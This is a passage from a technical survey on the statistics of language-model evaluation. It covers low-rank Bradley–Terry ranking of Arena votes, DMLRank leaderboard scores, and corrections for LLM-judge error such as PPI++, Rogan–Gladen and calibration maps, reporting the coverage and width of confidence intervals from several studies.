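Here $\ell_{mk}$ is the model's level of skill k, and $a_{tk}$ is how much the task depends on that skill. Within each task this is the Bradley–Terry model. The sum makes Θ a matrix of rank r, hence the term "low rank." With 30 AI models and ten tasks, a separate Bradley–Terry model for each task gives 290 free parameters in total, while a rank-three Θ has 108. A vote on a coding question can then also provide information about math, to the extent that the two tasks use the same skills.

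The quantity of interest is the gap between two models' scores on one task. Plugging in the fitted matrix would carry over its errors, so Li and colleagues add a correction:

$$\hat\psi = \hat\Theta_{t,m} - \hat\Theta_{t,m'} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat h_i\,(Y_i - \hat p_i).$$

$Y_i$ is 1 if the first model in vote $i$ won and 0 otherwise, and $\hat p_i$ is the predicted chance that it would win. The weight $\hat h_i$ depends on how informative the vote is about this gap. The correction makes the estimator orthogonal, and Li and colleagues cross-fit the matrix, the predictions and the weights. The influence value of a vote is $\hat h_i(Y_i - \hat p_i)$ minus its average over all votes.

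### From score gaps to ranks

A model's rank depends on the signs of its gaps to all the other models. To rank one of 30 models on one task, Li and colleagues estimate its 29 gaps and apply the same Gaussian multipliers to the influence values of every gap. They then set the width of the 29 intervals with the simultaneous procedure described earlier, including the division by standard errors.

The intervals can be converted to ranks by counting. Suppose two competitors are clearly better than the model, 20 are clearly worse, and the intervals for the other seven include zero. The model's rank is then between 3 and 10, so it has a certificate for the top ten. If only 19 competitors were clearly worse, the rank could be as low as 11 and the top-ten question would be unresolved. If ten were clearly better, the model would have a certificate that it is outside the top ten. These conclusions are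 correct whenever all 29 intervals contain the true gaps.

The set of gaps depends on the claim. Ranking one model on all ten tasks at once involves 290 gaps, so the intervals must be wider, although the estimates stay the same.

One advantage of multipliers here is that they work even if some gaps are redundant. The gap between models A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, so a covariance matrix of all three has no inverse, but the multiplier method doesn't require one. Multipliers are not necessarily faster, though. With 81,150 votes and 290 gaps, each draw combines about 23 million influence values. Li and colleagues point out that drawing normal vectors with the gaps' covariance matrix gives the same distribution. That matrix has only about 84,000 entries, so once it is computed, each draw would need far less arithmetic.

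### Coverage in simulation and on Arena votes

Li and colleagues first simulated 50 models on 50 tasks, with a true rank of five and 16,000 votes, and compared their method with separate Bradley–Terry fits for each task. Their rank intervals contained the true rank in 100% of cases, compared with 96.7% for the separate fits, and gave a correct top-ten decision in 29% of cases, compared with 8%. Their average interval was still 37 places wide, compared with 45.

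Rank intervals tend to be conservative, because a score gap can fall outside its interval without making the rank wrong. Full coverage of the ranks is therefore only weak evidence that the underlying standard errors are right. A more direct test checked the joint 95% region for two gaps that share a model. The region covered the true gaps in 95.0% of 500 simulations, although the estimated standard errors were about 11% and 4% above the actual ones. Some bias or unusually large errors probably offset the extra width.

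They then used 81,150 votes from Arena, formerly called LMArena, on 30 models and ten task categories. They set the rank to three and treated separate Bradley–Terry fits to all the votes as the truth. The table shows their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with rank intervals for all ten tasks at once. A task counts as resolved if the model's whole interval is either inside or outside the top ten.

| Share of votes used | Coverage per task, low-rank | Coverage per task, separate fits | Resolved, low-rank | Resolved, separate fits |
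|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.8% | 100% | 22% | 4% |
| 30% | 99.8% | 100% | 43% | 12% |
| 50% | 98.4% | 100% | 74% | 27% |
| 100% | 95.8% | 100% | 87% | 61% |

The low-rank method resolves many more cases, especially when votes are scarce. But coverage is measured against a reference computed from the same votes, which makes high coverage easier to achieve. Estimates from a random half of the votes differ from the full-set estimates by only about 71% as much as they differ from the true values, so intervals of the right width should cover the reference more often than the truth. With all the votes, the separate fits match the reference by construction.

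Coverage of 95.8% per task also does not establish that the intervals meet their target, which is to be correct for all ten tasks together in 95% of trials. If 4.2% of the intervals are wrong, the share of trials with at least one wrong interval could be anywhere from 4.2%, if the errors all occur in the same trials, to 42%, if they all occur in different trials.

### If the rating model is wrong

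Neither the simulation nor the Arena experiment deliberately breaks the assumptions of the rating model, but two patterns in the Arena results may show what happens when those assumptions fail. Coverage falls as the number of votes grows, which is what a fixed bias would produce, because the intervals narrow around the wrong value. The low-rank method also finds the top five more accurately than separate fits when it has 20% of the votes or fewer, but less accurately when it has half of them. Both patterns could also arise because the experiment treats the separate fits as the truth, so noise in those fits counts against any method that smooths it out.

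Three skills account for more than 94% of the "energy" of the reference scores. If "energy" means the sum of squares, the part left out is typically up to about a quarter the size of a score, since √0.06 is about 0.24. Some of this is noise, but any real part biases the gaps. The correction term can't remove this bias, because it cancels only errors that a rank-three matrix could have. Multipliers can't reveal it either, for the reasons given earlier. An evaluator could check for it by raising the rank and seeing whether the gaps change by more than their standard errors.

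The Bradley–Terry form can fail even within one task. Suppose model A beats B in 70% of votes, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the fitted ratings are equal. If the site hardly ever compares A with C, the fit rates A well above C and predicts that A would win about 84% of their contests, when it actually wins 30%. Adding more skills would not fix this, because any set of scores implies a consistent order within a task.

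### A leaderboard score that does not need Bradley–Terry

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining the score directly from the chances of winning. Its method, DMLRank, uses machine learning to estimate $\mu_{jk}(x)$, the chance that people prefer model j to model k on prompt x. The score is the average over prompts of a chosen function F of these chances. The simplest choice gives the Borda score, a model's average chance of beating the others. In the three-model example, each model has a Borda score of 50%, however many votes each pair receives.

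F could instead be rank centrality, which scores each model by the share of time a hypothetical rater spends on it while repeatedly switching between models according to these preferences. F could also give the Bradley–Terry ratings that come closest to the log-odds of all pairs, with equal weight on each pair. These ratings are a well-defined summary even if no set of ratings fits the votes exactly.

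The influence function is

$$\varphi = \sum_{j \neq k} w_{jk}\,J_{jk}\,e_{jk} + F(\mu(X)) - \theta.$$

Here $e_{jk}$ is the vote (1 if model j won and 0 if not) minus $\mu_{jk}$, and $J_{jk}$ is the change in F per unit change in $\mu_{jk}$. The weight $w_{jk}$ is $1/\pi_{jk}$ if someone voted on the pair and 0 otherwise, where $\pi_{jk}$ is the chance that someone votes on it. This is the same orthogonal estimator as for partly labelled answers, with votes in place of human grades. DMLRank estimates $\mu$ and, if necessary, $\pi$ with cross-fitting.

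In a simple case, a site with 20 models picks each of the 380 ordered pairs equally often and collects one vote per prompt, so $\pi$ is 1/380. For the Borda score, J is 1/38, so each vote on a model enters its influence value with a weight of 10. With 32,980 prompts and models that are equally likely to win on every prompt, the standard error is 0.87 points, the same as for a plain win rate from the 3,298 votes that involve a given model. Without the vote term, the influence values would all be zero and the interval would have no width.

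Frauen and colleagues found something similar in real data when they applied DMLRank to Chatbot Arena votes on 32,980 prompts and 20 models. They also computed plug-in scores, which average $F(\hat\mu)$ without the vote term. The two sets of scores were similar, but the plug-in intervals had almost no width. The simulations show how such narrow intervals affect coverage. Each range covers sample sizes of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, with 100 runs each.

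| Score | Coverage without the vote term | Coverage with the vote term |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 15–20% | 94–97% |
| Bradley–Terry projection | 5–9% | 85–90% |
| Rank centrality | 5–12% | 91–95% |

The vote term helps greatly, but the Bradley–Terry projection's intervals still covered the truth in only 265 of 300 runs (88%), which is too far below 95% to be chance. This is probably because the projection uses log-odds, which change steeply when one model nearly always wins, and this curvature makes the remainder in the influence function expansion larger. The Borda score has no such curvature because it is a plain average of the win probabilities.

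DMLRank computes the covariance of the influence values in closed form and adjusts the intervals for multiple testing. Gaussian multipliers applied to the same values would reproduce that covariance, so they would not fix the low coverage of the projection. They could give somewhat narrower simultaneous intervals than an adjustment that ignores the correlation between scores.

Frauen and colleagues also tested simulated preferences that depart gradually from the Bradley–Terry form. An estimator that assumes this form has the smallest error when the form is correct, but the projection, which does not rely on that assumption, is more accurate when the form is wrong. They report estimation error rather than coverage, so the test shows that the estimates remain accurate but not whether the intervals still contain the true value at the stated rate.

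DMLRank can take a language model judge's verdict as an extra input when it predicts votes. A poor judge makes the predictions less precise, but the human votes still correct the score. Frauen and colleagues cite an earlier method (Chatzi and colleagues, 2024) that ranks models with prediction-powered inference but covers only particular definitions of a ranking. In all these ranking experiments the final correction comes from human votes, and SIREN's questions have an answer key. None of these experiments perturbs the influence values of a safety score corrected for a judge's errors.

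The protection that votes provide depends on how they arise. DMLRank assumes that, for prompts with the same recorded features, whether people vote on a pair has nothing to do with which answer they prefer. This assumption fails if users vote mainly when one model annoys them. DMLRank also requires every pair to have a reasonable chance of a vote. If the site compares two models on only one prompt in 10,000, each vote on that pair gets a weight of 10,000 before the multiplication by J, and a few votes can dominate the score.

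## Experiments on scores corrected for judge error

The main studies of judge correction compute intervals from a closed-form variance or by refitting the correction on resampled data, not with the wild bootstrap. Their results still apply to the wild bootstrap because, for a single score, a wild bootstrap of the full influence values gives the same standard error as the formula. If an interval that accounts for calibration error still misses the target, the wild bootstrap would not have helped.

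### One weight for the judge

Chen and colleagues compare the corrections through their influence functions. If the calibration answers are a random sample and the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, a little algebra shows that the corrections differ to first order only in λ, the weight on the judge's verdicts. Write V for a verdict (1 for a pass), Y for a human label and p for the judge's pass rate. The influence value is λ(V − p) for a test answer and (Y − θ) − λ(V − p) for a calibration answer. With n test answers and m calibration answers, the variance is

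$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\lambda^2\,p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y - \lambda V)}{m}.$$

This formula gives all the standard errors quoted earlier for the opening example, which had 1,000 test answers, 200 calibration answers and a J of 0.6.

| Method | λ | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 3.5 |
| PPI++ | 0.52 | 2.9 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 1 | 3.4 |
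| Rogan–Gladen | 1/J = 1.67 | 5.2 |

PPI++ is the compromise described earlier, with λ chosen to minimize the variance. The best λ shrinks to zero as J does, so a judge that guesses at random gets no weight. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so it gives a weak judge more weight. When half of the answers are correct, the judge passes half of all answers, and the test set is very large, then the best λ equals J and the Rogan–Gladen standard error is 1/J times that of PPI++.

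A wild bootstrap would draw a separate multiplier for every test and calibration answer. It would not need a term for the error in λ, because λ multiplies the difference between two pass rates with the same expected value. If the calibration answers have a different mix from the test answers, the expected pass rates differ, and the Rogan–Gladen correction needs the longer influence values derived earlier.

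### Coverage in simulation and on Arena votes

Chen and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets per setting, each with 2,000 answers, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. The 90% intervals for all the corrected scores had roughly the right coverage, though Rogan–Gladen intervals tended to cover the true score too often when labels were few and the judge was weak. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

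They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers, and J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. In each of 1,000 random splits, they used a tenth of the votes as human labels and tested whether the correction recovered the win rate among all the votes.

| Method | Coverage of 90% interval | Mean width (points) |
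|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76–96 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | Slightly above 90% | 35–44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27–30 |

Intervals around the raw verdicts had 0% coverage in several of these comparisons. But these judges added no visible precision to the corrected intervals, which were no narrower than the human labels alone would give. For 41 to 49 votes, the textbook formula gives a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide.

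The Rogan–Gladen intervals are so wide that they barely narrow down the win rate. With about 49 labels and a J of 0.14, the standard error of the estimated J is also about 0.14, so an ordinary sampling error could make the estimated J, which is the denominator, zero. A wild bootstrap of the influence function would be unreliable here even with every calibration term included, because an influence function describes the effect of small errors. The evaluator needs more labels, a better judge or an estimator that does not divide by J.

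Lee and colleagues had better results with Rogan–Gladen on other Arena votes. They estimated win rates for six models using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, with a tenth of the votes for calibration and the rest as the test set. Over 100 random splits, their 95% intervals covered the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, and were 18 to 27 points wide on average. In both studies, the "true" win rate is calculated from the same votes that the method samples, so intervals meant to allow for new prompts should cover it slightly too often.

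### Where to spend the labels

When a chatbot is usually wrong, the corrected score depends mostly on how often the judge passes incorrect answers. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, and then divide the remaining labels according to

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \Big(\frac{1}{\hat p} - 1\Big)\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat q_0}{1-\hat q_1}}.$$

Here $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of incorrect and correct calibration answers, $\hat p$ is the pass rate, and $\hat q_0$ and $\hat q_1$ are the specificity and sensitivity. Suppose the opening judge grades a chatbot that is right 10% of the time. The judge would pass 36% of the answers, and the rule would use about 151 of the 200 labels for incorrect answers. The standard error would then be 6.2 points, compared with 7.3 for an even split.

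An evaluator often does not need the rule. A random sample of this chatbot's answers would contain about 180 incorrect and 20 correct ones, which gives a standard error of 5.8 points. The rule does worse here than random sampling because it assumes a nearly perfect judge, whose pass rate would be close to the true accuracy. It is more useful when the evaluator can choose from answers that people have already labelled.

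### How many labels a judge can replace

Lee and colleagues also ask when the correction is better than ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the test set is unlimited, Rogan–Gladen has the smaller variance only when both rates are above about 85% and the accuracy being estimated is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met their condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers.

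PPI++ can ignore a bad judge, so in large samples it is never worse than the human labels alone. But there is a limit to how much it can gain. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and labels can multiply the effective number of human labels by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. In the opening example ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels can be worth at most 320, however many answers the judge grades. With 1,000 test answers they are worth about 290.

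ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is correct. The judge can then at most double the effective number of labels. These conditions usually hold when an older model judges a newer, better one on a task where judging is about as hard as answering. The bound does not apply if judging is much easier than answering, for example because the judge has a reference answer. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw the effective number of labels more than double, and only when the best available models judged much weaker ones.

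High agreement between a judge and people does not guarantee that fewer human labels are needed. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with people on 90% of them, but its verdicts give no information about which answers are wrong.

### Refitting a map from graded scores

A single weight may not be enough when the judge gives ratings. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge with three ratings. The true quality of an answer averaged 1 for the lowest rating, 2 for the middle one and up to 9 for the highest. With a top average of 9 and labels on 5% of 2,000 answers, the variance formulas imply a 90% interval 0.99 wide for basic prediction-powered inference, 0.62 for a straight-line map and 0.42 for a map with a separate value for each rating. All three had roughly the right coverage, as the theory predicts when the answers to label are chosen at random.

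Landesberg and Narayan tested a more flexible map in Causal Judge Evaluation. They collected answers from five systems to 4,961 Arena prompts. The systems were Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with another random seed, the same model with a different prompt, Llama 3.1 405B and a deliberately unhelpful system. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per answer, provided ratings in place of human labels, so the target is GPT-5's average rating.

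Their estimator is the orthogonal one from earlier, which adds the average residual of the labelled answers to the average prediction. It uses cross-fitting, so each residual comes from a map fitted without that answer or any other answer to the same prompt. The bootstrap works as follows:

1. Resample the prompts, keeping all the answers to each prompt together.
2. Draw again if the resample contains too few labels.
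3. Refit the map and recompute both averages.
4. Repeat 2,000 times.

The table compares this with two intervals for the uncorrected average of the predictions. One treats the map as known. The other adds the fitting error, estimated with a jackknife that refits the map with one fold of labels left out at a time.

| Prompts | Share labelled | Map treated as known | Jackknife | Bootstrap with bias correction |
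|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5% | 21% | 85% | 93% |
| 250 | 25% | 43% | 86% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 21% | 75% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 35% | 83% | 95% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 15% | 70% | 97% |
| 2,500 | 25% | 52% | 85% | 99% |

These are coverage figures for nominal 95% intervals. Each comes from 50 random seeds, so differences of a few points between neighbouring rows mean little. Intervals around the raw judge scores had 0% coverage.

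Most of the gap between the first and second methods comes from omitting fitting error, which an influence term for the calibration data would account for. The gap between the second and third is harder to interpret because the third method uses a different estimator and also computes the interval differently. Landesberg and Narayan attribute part of this gap to bias, which a better variance estimate alone would not remove.

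A wild bootstrap should start from the corrected estimator too. Isotonic regression produces a step function and has no simple influence value, but the orthogonal estimator does not need one. All the answers to a prompt would share a multiplier. With 250 prompts and 5% labelled, only about 12 residuals would reflect the calibration error, so the wild bootstrap might not match the refitted bootstrap's 93% coverage.

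From version 0.11, the accompanying software package, *CJE*, does not refit by default. Its default intervals come from a formula that groups answers by prompt and includes the error of fitting the map, and the bootstrap is optional. In a corrected rerun of the Arena experiment, these intervals covered the reference mean 93.9% of the time, or 95.6% with answer length as an extra input to the map. These figures are averages over 25 combinations of sample size and label share, with 50 seeds each. The rerun is the closest evidence available for the wild bootstrap on a calibrated judge, because applying multipliers to suitable influence values would also give a closed-form variance grouped by prompt.

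One check used physicians' grades for 29,511 HealthBench records. As judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 overstated the share of criteria that answers met by 24.5 and 13.0 points, respectively. With 5% of the labels revealed, the calibrated estimates were within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the full result. The check was replayed with only one random seed, so it shows that the bias shrank but does not measure coverage.

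Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 Arena votes, where J averaged 0.41. Both methods' intervals had about the right coverage, but Rogan–Gladen's extended 13.5 points either side of the estimate and theirs extended 1.5, a ratio of nine. For yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, the theory above predicts that Rogan–Gladen's intervals would be about 2.4 times as wide. The judge's graded scores could explain the rest of the difference only if they accounted for about 94% of the variance in the votes, which is implausible for a judge this weak. The comparison therefore probably overstates what an evaluator would gain from their method.

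### Borrowed calibration

The coverage figures for Causal Judge Evaluation leave out the unhelpful system. Landesberg and Narayan fitted the map on the base system's answers, and it overstated the unhelpful system's average rating by 31 points on a 100-point scale. They detected the error by labelling some of each system's answers and testing whether the average residual was zero. The other three systems passed. The unhelpful system still ranked last despite its inflated score.

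The cause is a wrong calibration rather than omitted fitting error, so detecting it requires labels from the new system. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels from each new system for the test. If a system fails, they advise refitting the map on labels from that system or reporting no level for it. They found a smaller error of the same kind when GPT-4o-mini judged its own code and overrated it by 6.5 points even after calibration.

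An example in the *CJE* documentation shows how the resulting interval can mislead. Two systems answer the same 20 synthetic prompts, and people label ten of the production system's answers and none of the candidate's. The production system scores 0.786 (interval 0.696 to 0.876), and the candidate scores 0.824 (interval 0.766 to 0.882). The candidate has the narrower interval despite having no labels, because its interval does not account for possible error in the borrowed map. An average map error of 0.038 on the candidate's answers would erase its lead, so the software marks the estimate as "borrowed calibration".

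A calibration map can also be wrong because the share of successes differs between the labelled answers and the test set. Landesberg and Narayan varied the share among the labelled answers while keeping the test set at about 51%. With 30% successes among the labels, their estimate was 14 points too low, and with 70% it was 14 points too high. The average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.7 points, as Lee and colleagues had predicted. Here the evaluator may not need new labels. An evaluator who knows that the labelled set contains 80% of the available successes and 20% of the failures can restore the original mix by weighting the labelled successes by 1.25 and the labelled failures by 5.

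### One calibration for two models

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler tested what happens when they don't, using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets.

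| Method | Math (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| PPI++, separate, twice the labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

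On biology, the shared calibration puts Gemma 33 points behind when it is actually ahead. The arithmetic is simple. With shared error rates, the false-pass rate cancels from the difference, which leaves

$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{\hat J}.$$

The correction only divides the raw difference by J, so it cannot change the sign unless J is negative. If the judge favours the wrong model, the correction makes the error larger. Dividing −12.7 by 0.38, the judge's J on Qwen's answers, gives −33.

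Fiedler's bootstrap resamples the calibration answers, so omitted fitting error is not the cause. A wild bootstrap would give both models the same multiplier for each shared calibration answer, and its interval would also be in the wrong place. Estimating the judge's error rates correctly for both models requires labels on answers from both.

As diagnostics, Fiedler recommends J for each model and the difference in J between the models being compared (ΔJ), both with intervals. On biology, J on Gemma's answers was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, and ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13. Both results are reasons not to use a shared calibration. On math, the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which includes zero, yet the shared calibration still put the wrong model confidently ahead. Fiedler therefore treats a ΔJ near zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing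 a calibration.

The error can be large even when ΔJ is zero. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one model's answers, and a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 on the other's. J is 0.6 for both, but the judge passes 30% of the first model's wrong answers and only 10% of the second's. A shared calibration would bias the difference between the models' corrected scores by 0.2/0.6, or about 33 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity across the models separately.

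Separate calibrations did not fully solve the biology case. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, which is close to zero for Gemma, so its interval spans more than 100 points. The first-order approximation breaks down here as it did in Chen and colleagues' Arena data. PPI++ found the right sign, but both of its intervals lie above the true difference, and doubling the labels did not help. Shared labels cannot explain this, since each model had its own. The calibration questions may have favoured Gemma more than the test questions did. PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled answers when the judge is weak, so such a difference would shift the estimate by almost the same amount.

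### Calibration moved between tasks

Calibration can also fail when the task changes. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks, including math, code and summarization. They fitted a calibration map on one task and applied it to another, for 1,176 combinations of judge, answering model and pair of tasks. They counted a transfer as harmful if it increased the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome.

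In the main set of 448 transfers, Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve with a slope and an intercept, was harmful 34% of the time. Temperature scaling, which has one parameter and only moves probabilities toward or away from 50%, was harmful 13% of the time, or 9% with 16 labels from the new task. For answers from a second model, transferred Platt scaling was harmful 24% of the time, and temperature scaling with 16 new labels was harmful 5% of the time. Four stronger judges had better raw probabilities, and transferred Platt scaling made those probabilities worse in 55% of cases.

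Some of this harm is probably fitting error. Each source map came from only 24 answers, and about a fifth of the Platt fits had a slope near zero, so they gave almost the same probability to every answer. An influence term could include that error in the interval for an average score. It could not correct a map if the relation between score and correctness is different on the new task, because that correction requires labels from the new task.

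Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference in accuracy between two tasks predicts harm. The correlation was 0.25 (interval −0.09 to 0.55) in the main set and 0.09 for the second answering model. They derived a formal test that rejects a map when its error must exceed a tolerance, but it caught only 13% of the bad maps even with 1,024 labels per task.

These results concern the probability attached to each answer, which can be wrong even when the average is right. In one of Afrin and Shihab's constructed examples, half of the answers have a score of 0.25 and half have 0.75. On the new task, 75% of the low-scoring answers and 25% of the high-scoring ones are correct. Every probability is wrong by 50 points, yet the average score and the accuracy are both 50%. A benchmark score requires only that the map's average error be zero, which Landesberg and Narayan's residual test checks. That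 test needs more than the 16 labels that were enough for temperature scaling, because if the map's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, an estimate of their average from 16 labels has a standard error of ten points.
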